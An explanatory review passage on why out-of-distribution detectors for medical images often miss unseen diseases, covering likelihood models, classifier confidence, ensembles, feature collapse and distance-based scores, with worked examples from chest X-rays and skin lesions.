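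The most direct test of the entropy explanation comes from Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*. They added faint random noise to images of house numbers, which raises their entropy without making them look more like photos or faces. Detection was very poor at first, but the AUROC rose to nearly 100% once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01. This isn't yet a usable detector, because it adds noise only to images already known to be foreign. Kim and Yoon then used a separate pretrained network to compare each new image with the training images, and added more noise the less similar it was. This worked, but the results were about as good when they gave the flow only the noise, without the image, so in that version all the information about whether the image was familiar came from the pretrained network.

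### Corrections help less with new classes

Because complexity distorts the likelihood, Serrà and colleagues subtract the number of bits a general-purpose compressor needs for an image from the number the density model needs. An image scores as abnormal if the density model encodes it poorly compared with the compressor. The table shows their AUROCs for a flow trained on CIFAR10, using a compressor called FLIF.

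| OOD images | Likelihood alone | Corrected for complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Single flat colours | 2% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.1% | 100% |
| House numbers | 8% | 95% |
| Photos of other objects (CIFAR100) | 58% | 74% |
| Random noise | 100% | 100% |

The correction fixed the worst failures on foreign images but helped much less with CIFAR100, whose photos resemble the training photos but show different kinds of objects. With another type of density model, the AUROC on CIFAR100 rose only from 53% to 54%.

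Ren and colleagues saw a similar difference when they trained a second model on deliberately corrupted data, so that it would learn mainly the background, and divided the original model's likelihood by the second model's. This raised the AUROC for handwritten digits from 9% to over 99%. For DNA sequences, where the OOD examples came from bacteria discovered after those in the training data, the AUROC rose only from 63% to 76%, and bacteria genetically closer to the known ones were harder to detect. The DNA test is a better parallel to an unseen disease than house numbers are, because the new sequences have the same format as the known ones and come from related organisms.

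Another idea is to flag images whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that a set of foreign images could still match the training data's likelihood by coincidence, if its poor fit and low entropy cancelled out. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) also describes cases where this kind of test fails.

These results suggest that a density model trained on X-rays will probably catch a detailed colour photo, because complex images tend to receive low likelihoods, but is more likely to miss a blank exposure or a nearly black film. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) lists this likelihood failure among the known weaknesses of generative models. Some medical detectors don't model pixels. The one in *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025), for example,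 fits a normalizing flow to the features of an existing network, so its density depends on what those features record and not directly on how smooth the image is.

### Reconstruction has a related weakness

Reconstruction detectors avoid likelihoods but rely on the assumption that the model will rebuild OOD scans badly. *Histogram- and Diffusion-Based Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) also makes this assumption. Whether it holds depends on how much information about the input reaches the model's output. The model can copy almost anything, including a foreign image, if too much gets through, but it rebuilds even ordinary scans badly if too little does.

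In *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, Graham and Nachev (2022) deal with this by using noise to control how much information about the image reaches a diffusion model. They add different amounts of noise to the image, have the model reconstruct each noisy version, and combine the reconstruction errors. A lightly noised image is easy to reconstruct because most of the original survives. When there is a lot of noise, the model has to use what it learned in training to fill in what is missing, so a house number given to a model trained on faces should come back looking more like a face. In *Unsupervised 3D out-of-distribution detection with latent diffusion models*, Graham, Pinaya and colleagues (2023) extended the method to three-dimensional medical scans by running the diffusion model on a compressed version of each scan.

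If a model replaces a small tumour with healthy tissue, the error is large at that spot, but averaging over the whole scan dilutes it, as in the patch calculation. Graham, Pinaya and colleagues also map where the errors occur, which keeps that local information.

### When medical detectors accept foreign images

Detectors built on a medical network's own output have let foreign images through for other reasons. In an early example, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, gave 49,101 natural photos to networks trained to detect diabetic retinopathy. They ran each image through the network repeatedly, with random parts of the network switched off, and counted the image as uncertain if the predictions varied widely.

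This was useful for its main purpose, finding retinal images that the network was likely to misdiagnose, but it was poor at separating out the photos. The photos had higher uncertainty on average, especially when the network's task was to detect moderate rather than mild disease, but many real retinal images were uncertain too. Uncertainty is highest near the boundary between healthy and diseased, where borderline retinas lie. A photo of a dog can be far from all the training images and still fall clearly on one side of that boundary, which gives it low uncertainty.

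Leibig and colleagues then tried a detector that did not use the diagnosis. They trained an autoencoder to compress the 512 features from just before the network's output into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. The reconstruction errors were clearly higher for the photos than for the retinal images. The network's features therefore contained evidence that the photos were foreign, but the uncertainty measure had used it poorly.

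González and colleagues found a similar contrast in CT scans when they gave spleen and colon scans to a network that outlines Covid-19 damage in the lungs. Energy scoring, which combines the network's raw outputs before they are turned into probabilities, had an AUROC of 50% on both, no better than guessing. This may be because most of any chest or abdominal scan contains no lung damage, so outputs for "no lesion" dominate the average. The "No-Instrument" class may have had a similar effect in OpenMIBOOD's surgical videos.

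The highest class probability did much better by AUROC, at 89% for both organs. But with the threshold set to pass 95% of the training scans, it accepted 85% of the spleen scans and 81% of the colon scans. AUROC summarises performance over every threshold, so a good AUROC does not guarantee that the detector works at the threshold a hospital chooses. Mahalanobis distance, computed on features from the middle of the network, had AUROCs of 96% and 98%. It accepted 7% of the spleen scans and none of the colon scans.

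The choice of layer mattered in a separate test on chest CT scans from two other collections, where the same distance reached 96% with features from the middle of the network and 50% with features from its last block. González and colleagues also tested chest scans from their own hospital, 50 from patients with Covid-19 and 50 from patients without it, most of whom had other lung conditions. The distance detector flagged 82% of the scans without Covid-19 and 86% of the scans with it, even though Covid-19 was the disease in the training data. Because the two rates were so similar, the 82% is not evidence that the detector recognizes unseen diseases. It was evidently responding to something that the hospital's scans had in common, such as the equipment or the patient group.

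### General and medical networks fail on different images

The clearest case of foreign images going undetected comes from networks that match images to text. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (Ju, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares CLIP, which was trained on general images and captions, with several networks trained on medical ones. These networks classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each known class and picking the closest match.

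Each of the three tests had two known classes. For retinal photographs, the known classes were healthy eyes and diabetic retinopathy, and the unseen diseases were glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration. For chest X-rays, the known classes were healthy lungs and pneumonia, and the unseen disease was Covid-19 pneumonia. For microscope images of lung tissue, the known classes were benign tissue and adenocarcinoma, and the unseen disease was squamous cell carcinoma. "Unseen" means that the list had no description of the disease, since a network's earlier training may have included the disease. In all three tests, the foreign images were 300 natural photos from ImageNet.

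| Network | Test | Natural photos (AUROC) | Unseen diseases (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Retina | 99.8% | 50.0% |
| CLIP | Chest X-ray | 100.0% | 42.3% |
| CLIP | Lung tissue | 99.8% | 37.6% |
| BioMedCLIP | Retina | 22.1% | 46.0% |
| BioMedCLIP | Chest X-ray | 47.9% | 45.8% |
| BioMedCLIP | Lung tissue | 63.3% | 51.0% |
| PMC-CLIP | Retina | 81.0% | 47.0% |
| PMC-CLIP | Chest X-ray | 19.4% | 51.5% |
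| PMC-CLIP | Lung tissue | 65.9% | 43.1% |

CLIP has the largest gap in the table and encodes the least medical knowledge. On retinal photographs and chest X-rays, it could not tell the two known classes apart (AUROCs of 50% and 47%), so its failure on a third diagnosis is unsurprising. It still recognised natural photos almost perfectly, so catching foreign images is no evidence that a network can perform the medical task.

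The medical networks did better on disease in some tests but were much worse at rejecting photos. BioMedCLIP rated most photos as more normal than real retinal images, and PMC-CLIP did the same on the X-ray task. Ju and colleagues observed that some medical networks assign nearly all natural photos to one class with high confidence. In their reply to reviewers, they attributed the weak results on photos to training on specialised medical data.

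The scoring method makes this mistake possible. It converts the similarities between the image and the descriptions into probabilities and uses the highest one as the confidence score. With two descriptions, that probability depends only on the difference between the two similarities. An X-ray with similarities of 0.30 and 0.20 gets the same confidence as a dog photo with 0.12 and 0.02, although the photo matches both descriptions poorly. Using the highest similarity directly would distinguish these two images. This change raised the AUROC on photos from 52% to 83% for QuiltNet, a pathology network, but lowered it from 76% to 74% for FLAIR, a retinal network.

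Some of the paper's other results are hard to assign to a network because its table of methods and its bar chart disagree. The table calls the X-ray network UniMedCLIP, but the scores it lists for the standard method (54% on the unseen disease, 63% on photos) match the chart's scores for MedCLIP. The chart gives UniMedCLIP 63% and 70%. QuiltNet scores 56% and 52% in the table but 74% and 69% in the chart. The results for CLIP, BioMedCLIP and PMC-CLIP appear only in the chart.

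Ju and colleagues' results for the X-ray network, whichever one it was, show that detection of foreign images can get worse as detection of unseen diseases improves. When they replaced the short class names with descriptions that mention the organ, the type of scan and the visible signs of disease, the AUROC rose from 54% to 71% on Covid-19 pneumonia but fell from 63% to 35% on photos. When they also fine-tuned the network on a small number of labelled X-rays, it reached 78% on Covid-19 pneumonia but only 44% on photos.

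## Why classifier confidence stays high on an unseen disease

An ordinary classifier's confidence has the same weakness as that of networks that compare images with written descriptions, because it too depends on how the known classes score relative to one another. Two formulas turn the last layer's outputs, one per class, into the most common confidence scores.

### Softmax and energy

The softmax function is the step that rescales the outputs $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for an image $x$ into probabilities:

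$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The largest of the class probabilities is the maximum softmax probability, which earlier sections called the highest class probability. It works as a detector score only if unfamiliar images produce similar probabilities across the classes.

Softmax discards the overall level of the outputs. Adding 10 to every output leaves every probability unchanged. The energy score keeps the level:

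$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k(x)/T}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$, the energy is minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator (*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2025). High energy marks an image as abnormal, so the score relies on unfamiliar images producing low outputs for all classes. In an example from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), a classifier was 100% confident about a known image and 99% confident about an image of a house number, but their energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11.

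The reasoning behind the energy score comes from density models, as *FEVER-OOD* (2024) explains. If $e^{z_k}$ were proportional to the joint probability of the image and class $k$, the sum over classes would be proportional to the density of the image, and high energy would mean a rare image. Training helps a little because it tends to lower the energy of the training images (*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2021), but it doesn't force the outputs to behave like densities. The usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding a constant to all of an image's outputs changes its energy but not the loss. Ordinary training also doesn't raise the energy of images showing diseases that are missing from the training set.

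On medical images, the energy score has not improved on the maximum softmax probability. In OpenMIBOOD, Gutbrod and colleagues measured an average near-OOD AUROC of 49% for energy and 53% for the softmax probability.

### A rib fracture at 98% confidence

Suppose a classifier has two classes, enlarged heart and collapsed lung. (Collapsed lung is pneumothorax, the unseen disease in the earlier example, but here it is a known one.) This is the pair from the fracture test by Berger and colleagues. Say that a film with a broken rib produces an output of 4 for enlarged heart and 0 for collapsed lung:

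$$p_{\text{heart}} = \frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^0} = \frac{54.6}{55.6} \approx 98\%$$

The patient's heart may be a normal size. A collapsed lung often leaves a visible edge with dark air beyond it, but this film shows no such edge because both lungs fill the chest. The classifier has only two classes, so evidence against a collapsed lung raises the probability of an enlarged heart as effectively as a wide heart would. The broken rib may not affect either output.

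The arithmetic of the last layer shows what the 98% measures. Each output is a weighted sum of the image's features $h$, plus a constant. In a two-class classifier, the probability of the first class is therefore

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $w$ is the difference between the two classes' weights and $b$ the difference between their constants. The boundary between the classes is where $w \cdot h + b = 0$, and confidence depends only on how far the image lies from it, not on whether any training films lie nearby. Moving away from the boundary raises confidence, including beyond the point where the training films end.

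| Outputs (heart, lung) | Confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 98.2% | −4.0 |
| 8, 0 | 99.97% | −8.0 |
| −6, −10 | 98.2% | 6.0 |
| 4, 4 | 50% | −4.7 |

The energy score would flag the image in the third row because both outputs are unusually low. It would miss the rib fracture if ordinary films of enlarged hearts also produce outputs of about 4 and 0. An image with outputs of 8 and 0 would look even more normal by either score, whatever it showed.

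In Berger's test, the classifier was slightly less confident on average for real fracture films than for films from known classes. ODIN separated the two groups better using the same classifier, so the classifier's responses contained some information that plain confidence did not capture.

### Surgical tools and skin lesions

High confidence on unfamiliar images is easy to find. The instrument classifier in OpenMIBOOD has a class called "Grasper". On frames from the kind of surgery it was trained on, its "Grasper" predictions had a mean confidence of 79%. Gutbrod and colleagues also tested it on frames from kidney operations performed on pigs with robotic instruments, and there its "Grasper" predictions had a mean confidence of 94%.

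The detectors that rely on the classifier's outputs averaged an AUROC of 34% on the pig operations, so they usually rated the unfamiliar frames as more normal than the known ones. The unfamiliar frames' features clustered near the Grasper class, and Gutbrod and colleagues suspect that the classifier uses this label for instruments that don't clearly belong to any other class. The frames also differed from the known ones in species, organ and equipment, but these differences didn't lower the classifier's confidence.

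Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, trained networks to tell melanoma from nevi (moles), and the networks performed about as well as dermatologists. They then tested one on two conditions missing from its training: actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun damage, and seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. The network was less confident about both conditions than about moles, but its confidence on each was not significantly different from its confidence on melanoma (P = 0.75 and P = 0.48).

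The non-significant difference suggests that a confidence threshold strict enough to flag most of the keratoses would also have flagged many melanomas, though it doesn't prove that the confidence was equal. The network gave melanomas lower confidence than moles, so low confidence mostly picked out melanomas, the harder of the two known classes.

Young and colleagues also tried networks trained with the "gambler's loss", which lets a network decline to classify difficult images. These networks rejected the keratoses no more often than the melanomas. Their training images were all moles or melanomas, so they could only learn to decline when it was hard to choose between those two.

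Calibration is another common remedy for overconfidence. A classifier is well calibrated if 98% of the predictions it makes with 98% confidence are correct. Young and colleagues calibrated their network on one set of images, but on teledermatology photos it was right 77% of the time when its confidence implied 91%. Perfect calibration on known diagnoses wouldn't help with the rib fracture either. Both available labels are wrong for that film, so the classifier's answer is wrong however confident it is.

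### When every output is low

Chest X-ray classifiers that assign each finding a separate yes-or-no probability calculate it from the output $z_k$ for that finding as $1/(1 + e^{-z_k})$, so an output of −4 gives 1.8%. Suppose a classifier was trained on ten findings that do not include pneumothorax. If a film of a pneumothorax produces −4 for all ten, the classifier is correct that none of them is present, but the film is classified as normal.

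A confidence score works poorly for this film however the developer defines it. If the detector flags films whose highest probability is low, it will also flag healthy patients, because their films produce ten low outputs too. If it instead measures how far each probability is from 50%, ten probabilities near zero count as high confidence, and the detector doesn't flag the film.

In *CheXseen*, Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) measured a version of this failure. Their X-ray models had outputs for three diseases and for "No Disease". They trained one model only on X-rays with none of six other diseases, such as pneumothorax and fracture. The training set for a second model also included X-rays with those six diseases, but without the disease labels. This model could still learn that such X-rays were not normal, because the "No Disease" label remained.

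On films that showed only unseen diseases, the first model's AUROC for separating disease from no disease was 2.8 points lower than the second's. When an unseen disease appeared alongside a known one, the difference was 0.4 points. Shi and colleagues conclude that a model may report "no disease" when an unseen disease appears alone, and warn that the resulting delay could be life-threatening. But the measured drop is modest, and a difference in AUROC doesn't show how many sick patients the model would label healthy. The explicit "No Disease" output may have kept the drop small, because training with it teaches the model what normal films look like, and a classifier with outputs only for named findings doesn't get that training.

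A classifier can also label a diseased scan as healthy if one of its competing classes means "healthy". OpenMIBOOD's Alzheimer's classifier chooses between Alzheimer's disease and "cognitively normal". Its outputs for the normal class were almost identical on brain scans with stroke lesions and on scans from its own dataset.

### Doubt is not unfamiliarity

Confidence-based detectors flag an image as unfamiliar when the classifier is unsure of its label. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that uncertainty about the label and unfamiliarity of the image are different quantities. For a patient with both an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung, the classifier might output 4 for each disease, which gives 50% confidence, although both diseases were in the training data. A confidence-based detector would flag this patient but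 accept the one with the rib fracture, an unseen disease that gets 98% confidence.

Li and colleagues demonstrated both errors on photographs. Some ImageNet photos contain objects from several ImageNet classes, which lowers a classifier's confidence in any one label. Confidence scores separated these photos from photos of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. Classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about ordinary ImageNet photos. Across 14 models and several test sets, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of known images also accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average.

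Errors in the training labels also make OOD images harder to tell apart from known classes. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) found that classifiers trained on noisy labels misclassify some images of known classes with low confidence, and that the scores of these images overlap with those of OOD images. Training methods that made the classifier more accurate did not always remove the overlap.

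Both kinds of check miss an unseen disease when the rest of the image looks like the training data. The classifier's confidence stays high if the disease doesn't resemble a mixture of the known classes. The rib fracture isn't halfway between an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung, so the film can fall well to one side of the boundary between them. The film also scores low on unfamiliarity if the heart, lungs and most of the ribs look like those in thousands of training films. To catch the fracture, a measure of unfamiliarity would have to respond to the break itself.

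### Ensembles and dropout

One possible solution is to compare the predictions of several classifiers. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same images, each with different random starting weights and with the images in a different order. Dropout, which Leibig and colleagues used on retinal images, approximates this by running one network repeatedly. Both methods are meant to produce predictions that agree on familiar images and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

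A standard formula separates this disagreement from ordinary doubt. If $\Theta$ stands for the varying weights and $Y$ for the label, then

$$\underbrace{\mathcal{H}\big(\mathbb{E}_\Theta[p(y \mid x, \Theta)]\big)}_{\text{total uncertainty}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\Theta\big[\mathcal{H}(p(y \mid x, \Theta))\big]}_{\text{doubt within members}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{I}(Y; \Theta)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

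$\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy, which for two classes runs from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (50/50). Researchers use "aleatoric uncertainty" for the doubt within members and "epistemic uncertainty" for the disagreement between them, which is measured as mutual information. The table applies the formula to an ensemble of four members.

| Members' probabilities of an enlarged heart | Total | Doubt within members | Disagreement |
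|---|---|---|---|
| 98%, 98%, 98%, 98% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 98%, 98%, 2%, 2% | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

The ensemble catches the rib fracture only if the film falls in the last row. But all four members were trained on the same films with the same two labels. If they all learned to rely on the edge of a collapsed lung, they will all detect no edge on the fracture film and choose "enlarged heart", as in the first row. *Not All Confusion Is Equal* (2026) describes a milder form of this problem in aircraft detection. When a class has very few training examples, the members of an ensemble can consistently reject it in favour of another class. Their disagreement is then close to zero because they lack data.

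Ensembles do help on photographs. *probly* (2026) found they clearly beat a single network on both near and far OOD sets for ImageNet. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) reports that disagreement detects new classes of small photos better than the maximum softmax probability. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) also got its best results from mutual information, but cautions that this may depend on the kind of shift. In image segmentation, where a network outlines structures pixel by pixel, *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) found ensembles the best option for OOD detection, although measured disagreement was far smaller than ordinary doubt in nearly all models.

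The medical results are weaker. In Berger's tests, an ensemble raised AUROC from 68% to 70% in one chest X-ray setting and slightly lowered it in the other. These tests used the ensemble's average confidence, so they don't show whether measuring disagreement among its members would have worked better. In OpenMIBOOD, dropout and a single run of the classifier both averaged 53% on near-OOD images. Part of the difference from photographs may be the number of classes, because ensemble members choosing between two labels instead of a thousand can disagree about an unfamiliar image in only one way.

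More training data can make disagreement between models less useful. Li and colleagues trained a final layer to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks, and estimated the uncertainty in its weights. As they added training images, the range of plausible weights narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single model. A hospital that adds a million X-rays of enlarged hearts and collapsed lungs to its training data should therefore expect the models in its ensemble to agree more, including on unseen conditions such as fractures.

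### Are detectors measuring the wrong thing?

A classifier trained only on known classes estimates which of those classes an image belongs to, whereas a detector needs to estimate whether the image comes from outside them. Based on the failures above, Li and colleagues argue that neither a different scoring formula nor an ensemble can fix this mismatch.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, support the theoretical part. The best possible score for separating two groups of images is the ratio of their densities:

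$$s^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}$$

This ratio doesn't involve the labels. Disagreement within an ensemble instead estimates regret, which is how much worse the classifier's prediction is than the best possible one. Paplhám and colleagues ranked 14 methods by how well they identified regret and by how well they detected OOD images. The two rankings were almost unrelated for small photos, with correlations of 0.18 on near-OOD sets and 0.04 on far-OOD sets. The correlations were higher for estimating age from faces, at 0.64 and 0.47, so the same methods sometimes do well at both.

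A developer who accepts Li's criticism will still find it hard to act on, because computing the ratio in the formula requires $p_{\text{ood}}$, the distribution of the images that the detector will have to catch. The developer can't know this distribution for diseases missing from the data, so any practical detector has to rely on a substitute. Confidence works reasonably well as a substitute when unfamiliar images tend to confuse the classifier, as house numbers did in Berger's photo test, but poorly when they resemble a known class.

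Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, replies to Li by showing that some very bad scores come from faulty tests. In a benchmark of scanned documents, a detector based on the network's internal responses scored an AUROC of only 33% on memos. The memos were supposed to be OOD, but both the network and the detector had trained on them. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 91%. Balachandran sees this as complementary to Li's argument because a better test can remove this fault but not the mismatch Li describes.

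A related problem may have lowered Berger's confidence result when lung opacity was a known class and pneumonia was an unseen finding. No film carried both labels, but pneumonia usually appears on an X-ray as an opacity, so "lung opacity" may have been a fair answer for many of the pneumonia films. Shi and colleagues left both labels out of their study to keep known and unseen diseases from overlapping.

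An earlier paper, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, proposed judging a detector by how many wrong predictions it catches, whether or not the images are OOD. If the classifier must choose one disease, the rib fracture still counts as an error to catch, because every available answer is wrong. If the classifier has ten yes-or-no outputs, this measure could hide the detector's failure to flag an unseen disease. Answering "no" to all ten is correct for the patient with pneumothorax, so a test that checks each output separately would find no error to catch.

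## Why learned features leave out an unseen disease

Distance scores don't use the classifier's answer, so they could in principle flag the film with the broken rib even though the classifier is 98% confident of an enlarged heart. But the features they compare come from the same network, and training shaped those features to tell the known diagnoses apart. The fracture can raise the score only if it changes the features and the distance formula gives that change enough weight.

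### What training keeps

During training, a network's weights change to reduce its errors on the known classes. A classifier for enlarged hearts and collapsed lungs therefore develops features that respond to the outline of the heart and the edge of the lung. A broken rib helps with neither diagnosis, so training does not encourage a feature that responds to it. If the training films contain no fractures, training does not suppress such a feature either, and the network may respond to a fracture by accident. For example, a collapsed lung often shows a thin line, so a feature that detects thin lines might also pick up a fracture.

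*The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* (2020) lists ignoring irrelevant details as a strength of classifiers. It lets a network give the same answer for patients who differ in build, age or posture. However, *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) describes how a network can discard so much of its input that OOD images end up with the same features as ordinary ones, which makes it impossible to detect them from the network's deep layers.

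### Feature collapse

Researchers call this feature collapse. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) demonstrate it with points on a plane in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. They trained a network to separate two round clusters, then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. The network mapped the whole plane almost onto a single line, because position along a line is enough to tell two clusters apart. One grid point that started far from both clusters landed on top of one of them, where any distance score would make it look ordinary.

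*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) relates this to neural collapse, the tendency of trained classifiers to give all images of one class nearly the same features. Suppose two patients have enlarged hearts and one of them also has a broken rib. If the classifier gives both X-rays the same features, no formula applied to those features can tell them apart.

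Van Amersfoort and colleagues also measured the effect on photos. They studied deep kernel learning, which places a Gaussian process on top of a network's features. A Gaussian process is a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, so it should be uncertain about unfamiliar images. Its training objective, however, includes the penalty

$$\log\left|K + \sigma^2 I\right|$$

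where $K$ records how similar the features of each pair of training images are, and $\sigma^2$ stands for noise. The penalty shrinks as the features move closer together, so training actively encourages collapse.

Their remedy limits how far the network $f$ can squeeze or stretch the distance between any two images $x$ and $x'$:

$$L_1\,\|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|f(x) - f(x')\| \;\le\; L_2\,\|x - x'\|$$

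The left side keeps different images from being mapped to the same point, and the right side keeps small changes in an image from causing large changes in its features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues approximate these limits with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and with a cap on how much each layer can stretch distances.

With CIFAR10 photos as in-distribution data and house numbers as OOD images, one version of deep kernel learning had an AUROC of 50% without the limits and 96% with them. Another version's AUROC rose from 88% to 96%. The networks with and without the limits also had different architectures, so the limits may not explain the whole improvement. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) credits most of the protection against collapse to the residual connections. It also tested networks that had to reconstruct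 their input as well as classify it, and found that features with no use in classification could still collapse completely.

The limits guarantee much less for an unseen disease than for foreign images such as house numbers. They force the features to change at least in proportion to the change in the pixels, but a hairline fracture changes very few pixels, while almost all of them differ between images of two healthy patients.

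Collapse is also hard to confirm. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that if collapse has occurred, some OOD images must lie exactly as far from the class centres as ordinary images do. So if the two groups' scores don't overlap, there is no collapse. Berger and colleagues saw heavy overlap between fracture films and known classes, which is consistent with collapse but doesn't prove it, because two images can be equally far from a centre in different directions.

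### Some of the missing information is still there

Shi and colleagues provide evidence against complete collapse in chest X-rays. They took the model trained only on films with none of six diseases and extracted features from its next-to-last layer. Using 200 new studies labelled by radiologists, they trained a small classifier on those features to recognize films with any of the six diseases. The classifier's AUROC on another 500 studies was 87.0%. Features from a model that had learned all six diseases gave 87.5%, so leaving the diseases out of training lowered the AUROC by only half a percentage point.

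The 87% probably overstates how well the features record the unseen diseases themselves. The test films included healthy patients, and separating sick from healthy is enough to score fairly well. Findings on chest X-rays also tend to occur together, which Shi and colleagues list as a limitation, so signs of a known disease can indicate an unseen one.

Even so, the features contained useful information about diseases that were absent from the model's training data. The small classifier could find it because it learned which combinations of features to use from 200 labelled studies. A detector for unseen diseases has no such examples. It weights changes according to how the training images vary, so it can give too little weight to the changes a disease causes.

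### Diseases that look like ordinary variation

Mahalanobis distance makes this decision explicitly. If $\phi(x)$ stands for the features of image $x$, the squared distance to the nearest class is

$$D^2(x) = \min_c \,(\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \,\Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average of the features in class $c$. The matrix $\Sigma$, the covariance, records how much the training features vary around their class averages and which ones vary together. Multiplying by its inverse divides each squared difference by the variance in that direction.

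A simple example is a network with two features and one class. Among ordinary patients, the features vary independently, the first with a variance of 25 and the second with a variance of 1. The first might track how white the lungs look, which depends on build, exposure and how deeply the patient breathed in. The second might track the shape of the ribs. If a disease shifts an average patient's film by 5, the squared distance is 5²/25 = 1 when the shift is along the first feature and 5²/1 = 25 when it is along the second.

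If both features follow bell curves, 95% of ordinary films have a squared distance below about 6. If the threshold is set there and sick patients vary as much as healthy ones, the detector catches only 13% of films with the first disease but more than 99% of films with the second. Both diseases change the features by the same amount, but the detector misses most films with the first because ordinary patients already differ from one another in that way.

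This weighting is often sensible, because without it the detector would constantly flag large patients and overexposed films. But it relies on disease appearing where healthy anatomy varies least, and many diseases appear elsewhere. For example, fluid in the lungs makes them look whiter, but so does a shallow breath, so healthy lungs also vary in brightness.

Residual scores take the same idea further by discarding the directions in which the training images vary most and measuring only what remains. If a residual score discards the first direction in the example, it gives the first disease no weight.

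| Score | Shift of 5 where variance is 25 | Shift of 5 where variance is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distance from the centre, squared | 25 | 25 |
| Mahalanobis distance, squared | 1 | 25 |
| Residual, squared | 0 | 25 |

Nearest-neighbour scores use no variances, only the distance from the new image's features to those of the $k$-th closest training image, $\|\phi(x) - \phi(z_k)\|$. This helps when the training data don't form a single round cluster. If the features of men and women form two separate clusters within a class, the class average lies in the gap between them. An image in that gap then has a small Mahalanobis distance and is scored as ordinary, but its nearest-neighbour distance is large because no training image is close by.

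Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that nearest neighbours did much better than Mahalanobis distance in networks that outline the liver on MRI and CT scans. They concluded that the bell-curve assumption behind Mahalanobis distance may not suit such networks. They counted a scan as OOD if the network outlined it badly, whatever the reason, so the result doesn't show that nearest neighbours find new diseases. Nearest neighbours wouldn't help much in the two-feature example, because a shift of 5 along the first direction is only one standard deviation, and plenty of ordinary films lie there.

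### The invisible gorilla

In a psychology experiment, people who counted basketball passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the game. Later studies found that people notice an unexpected object more easily when it resembles what they are watching for. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in detectors.

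Anthony and colleagues trained their main classifier to separate malignant from benign skin lesions, using only photos without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. The out-of-distribution (OOD) images contained ink or a colour chart. They sorted these images by whether the mark was similar in colour to the lesions, which are reddish brown on average, or different, such as black or green. They ran 40 detectors on seven benchmarks, which also covered chest X-rays and factory products.

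Most detectors did better on marks that resembled the lesions. Across the real ink and chart images, when the colour was unlike the lesions, average AUROC fell by 7.1 points for detectors that use features and by 1.5 points for those that use the classifier's confidence. But the confidence-based detectors often started from a much lower level, so their smaller drop doesn't make them the better choice. On colour charts unlike the lesions, the highest class probability scored 55%, compared with 95% for Mahalanobis distance.

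The ink results are uncertain because the red group contains only 22 images. Mahalanobis distance scored an AUROC of 77% on red ink and 64% on other colours, but with so few red images, chance alone could move the red-ink score by about 12 points either way. Averaging over 25 trained networks, as Anthony and colleagues did, doesn't remove this error, because every network scored the same 22 images. The chart results use more than 900 images per group, and the gap for Mahalanobis distance was only about one point there.

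Two controls make the effect more convincing. In the first, Anthony and colleagues recoloured only the charts in the photos. Turning lesion-coloured charts black lowered the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 96.7% to 93.8%. Giving the other charts the average colour of a lesion raised it from 95.4% to 96.1%. Both changes are small but in the predicted direction.

In the second control, the researchers changed what the classifier had to look for. They trained networks to recognize enlarged hearts, which appear bright on an X-ray, and tested Mahalanobis distance on X-rays with a small square added. Detection was about 6 points worse for the darkest squares than for the brightest. They then darkened the heart in every X-ray and trained new networks. This time, detection was about 4 points worse for the brightest squares than for the darkest. The squares were the same in both tests, so their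 brightness alone can't explain the difference.

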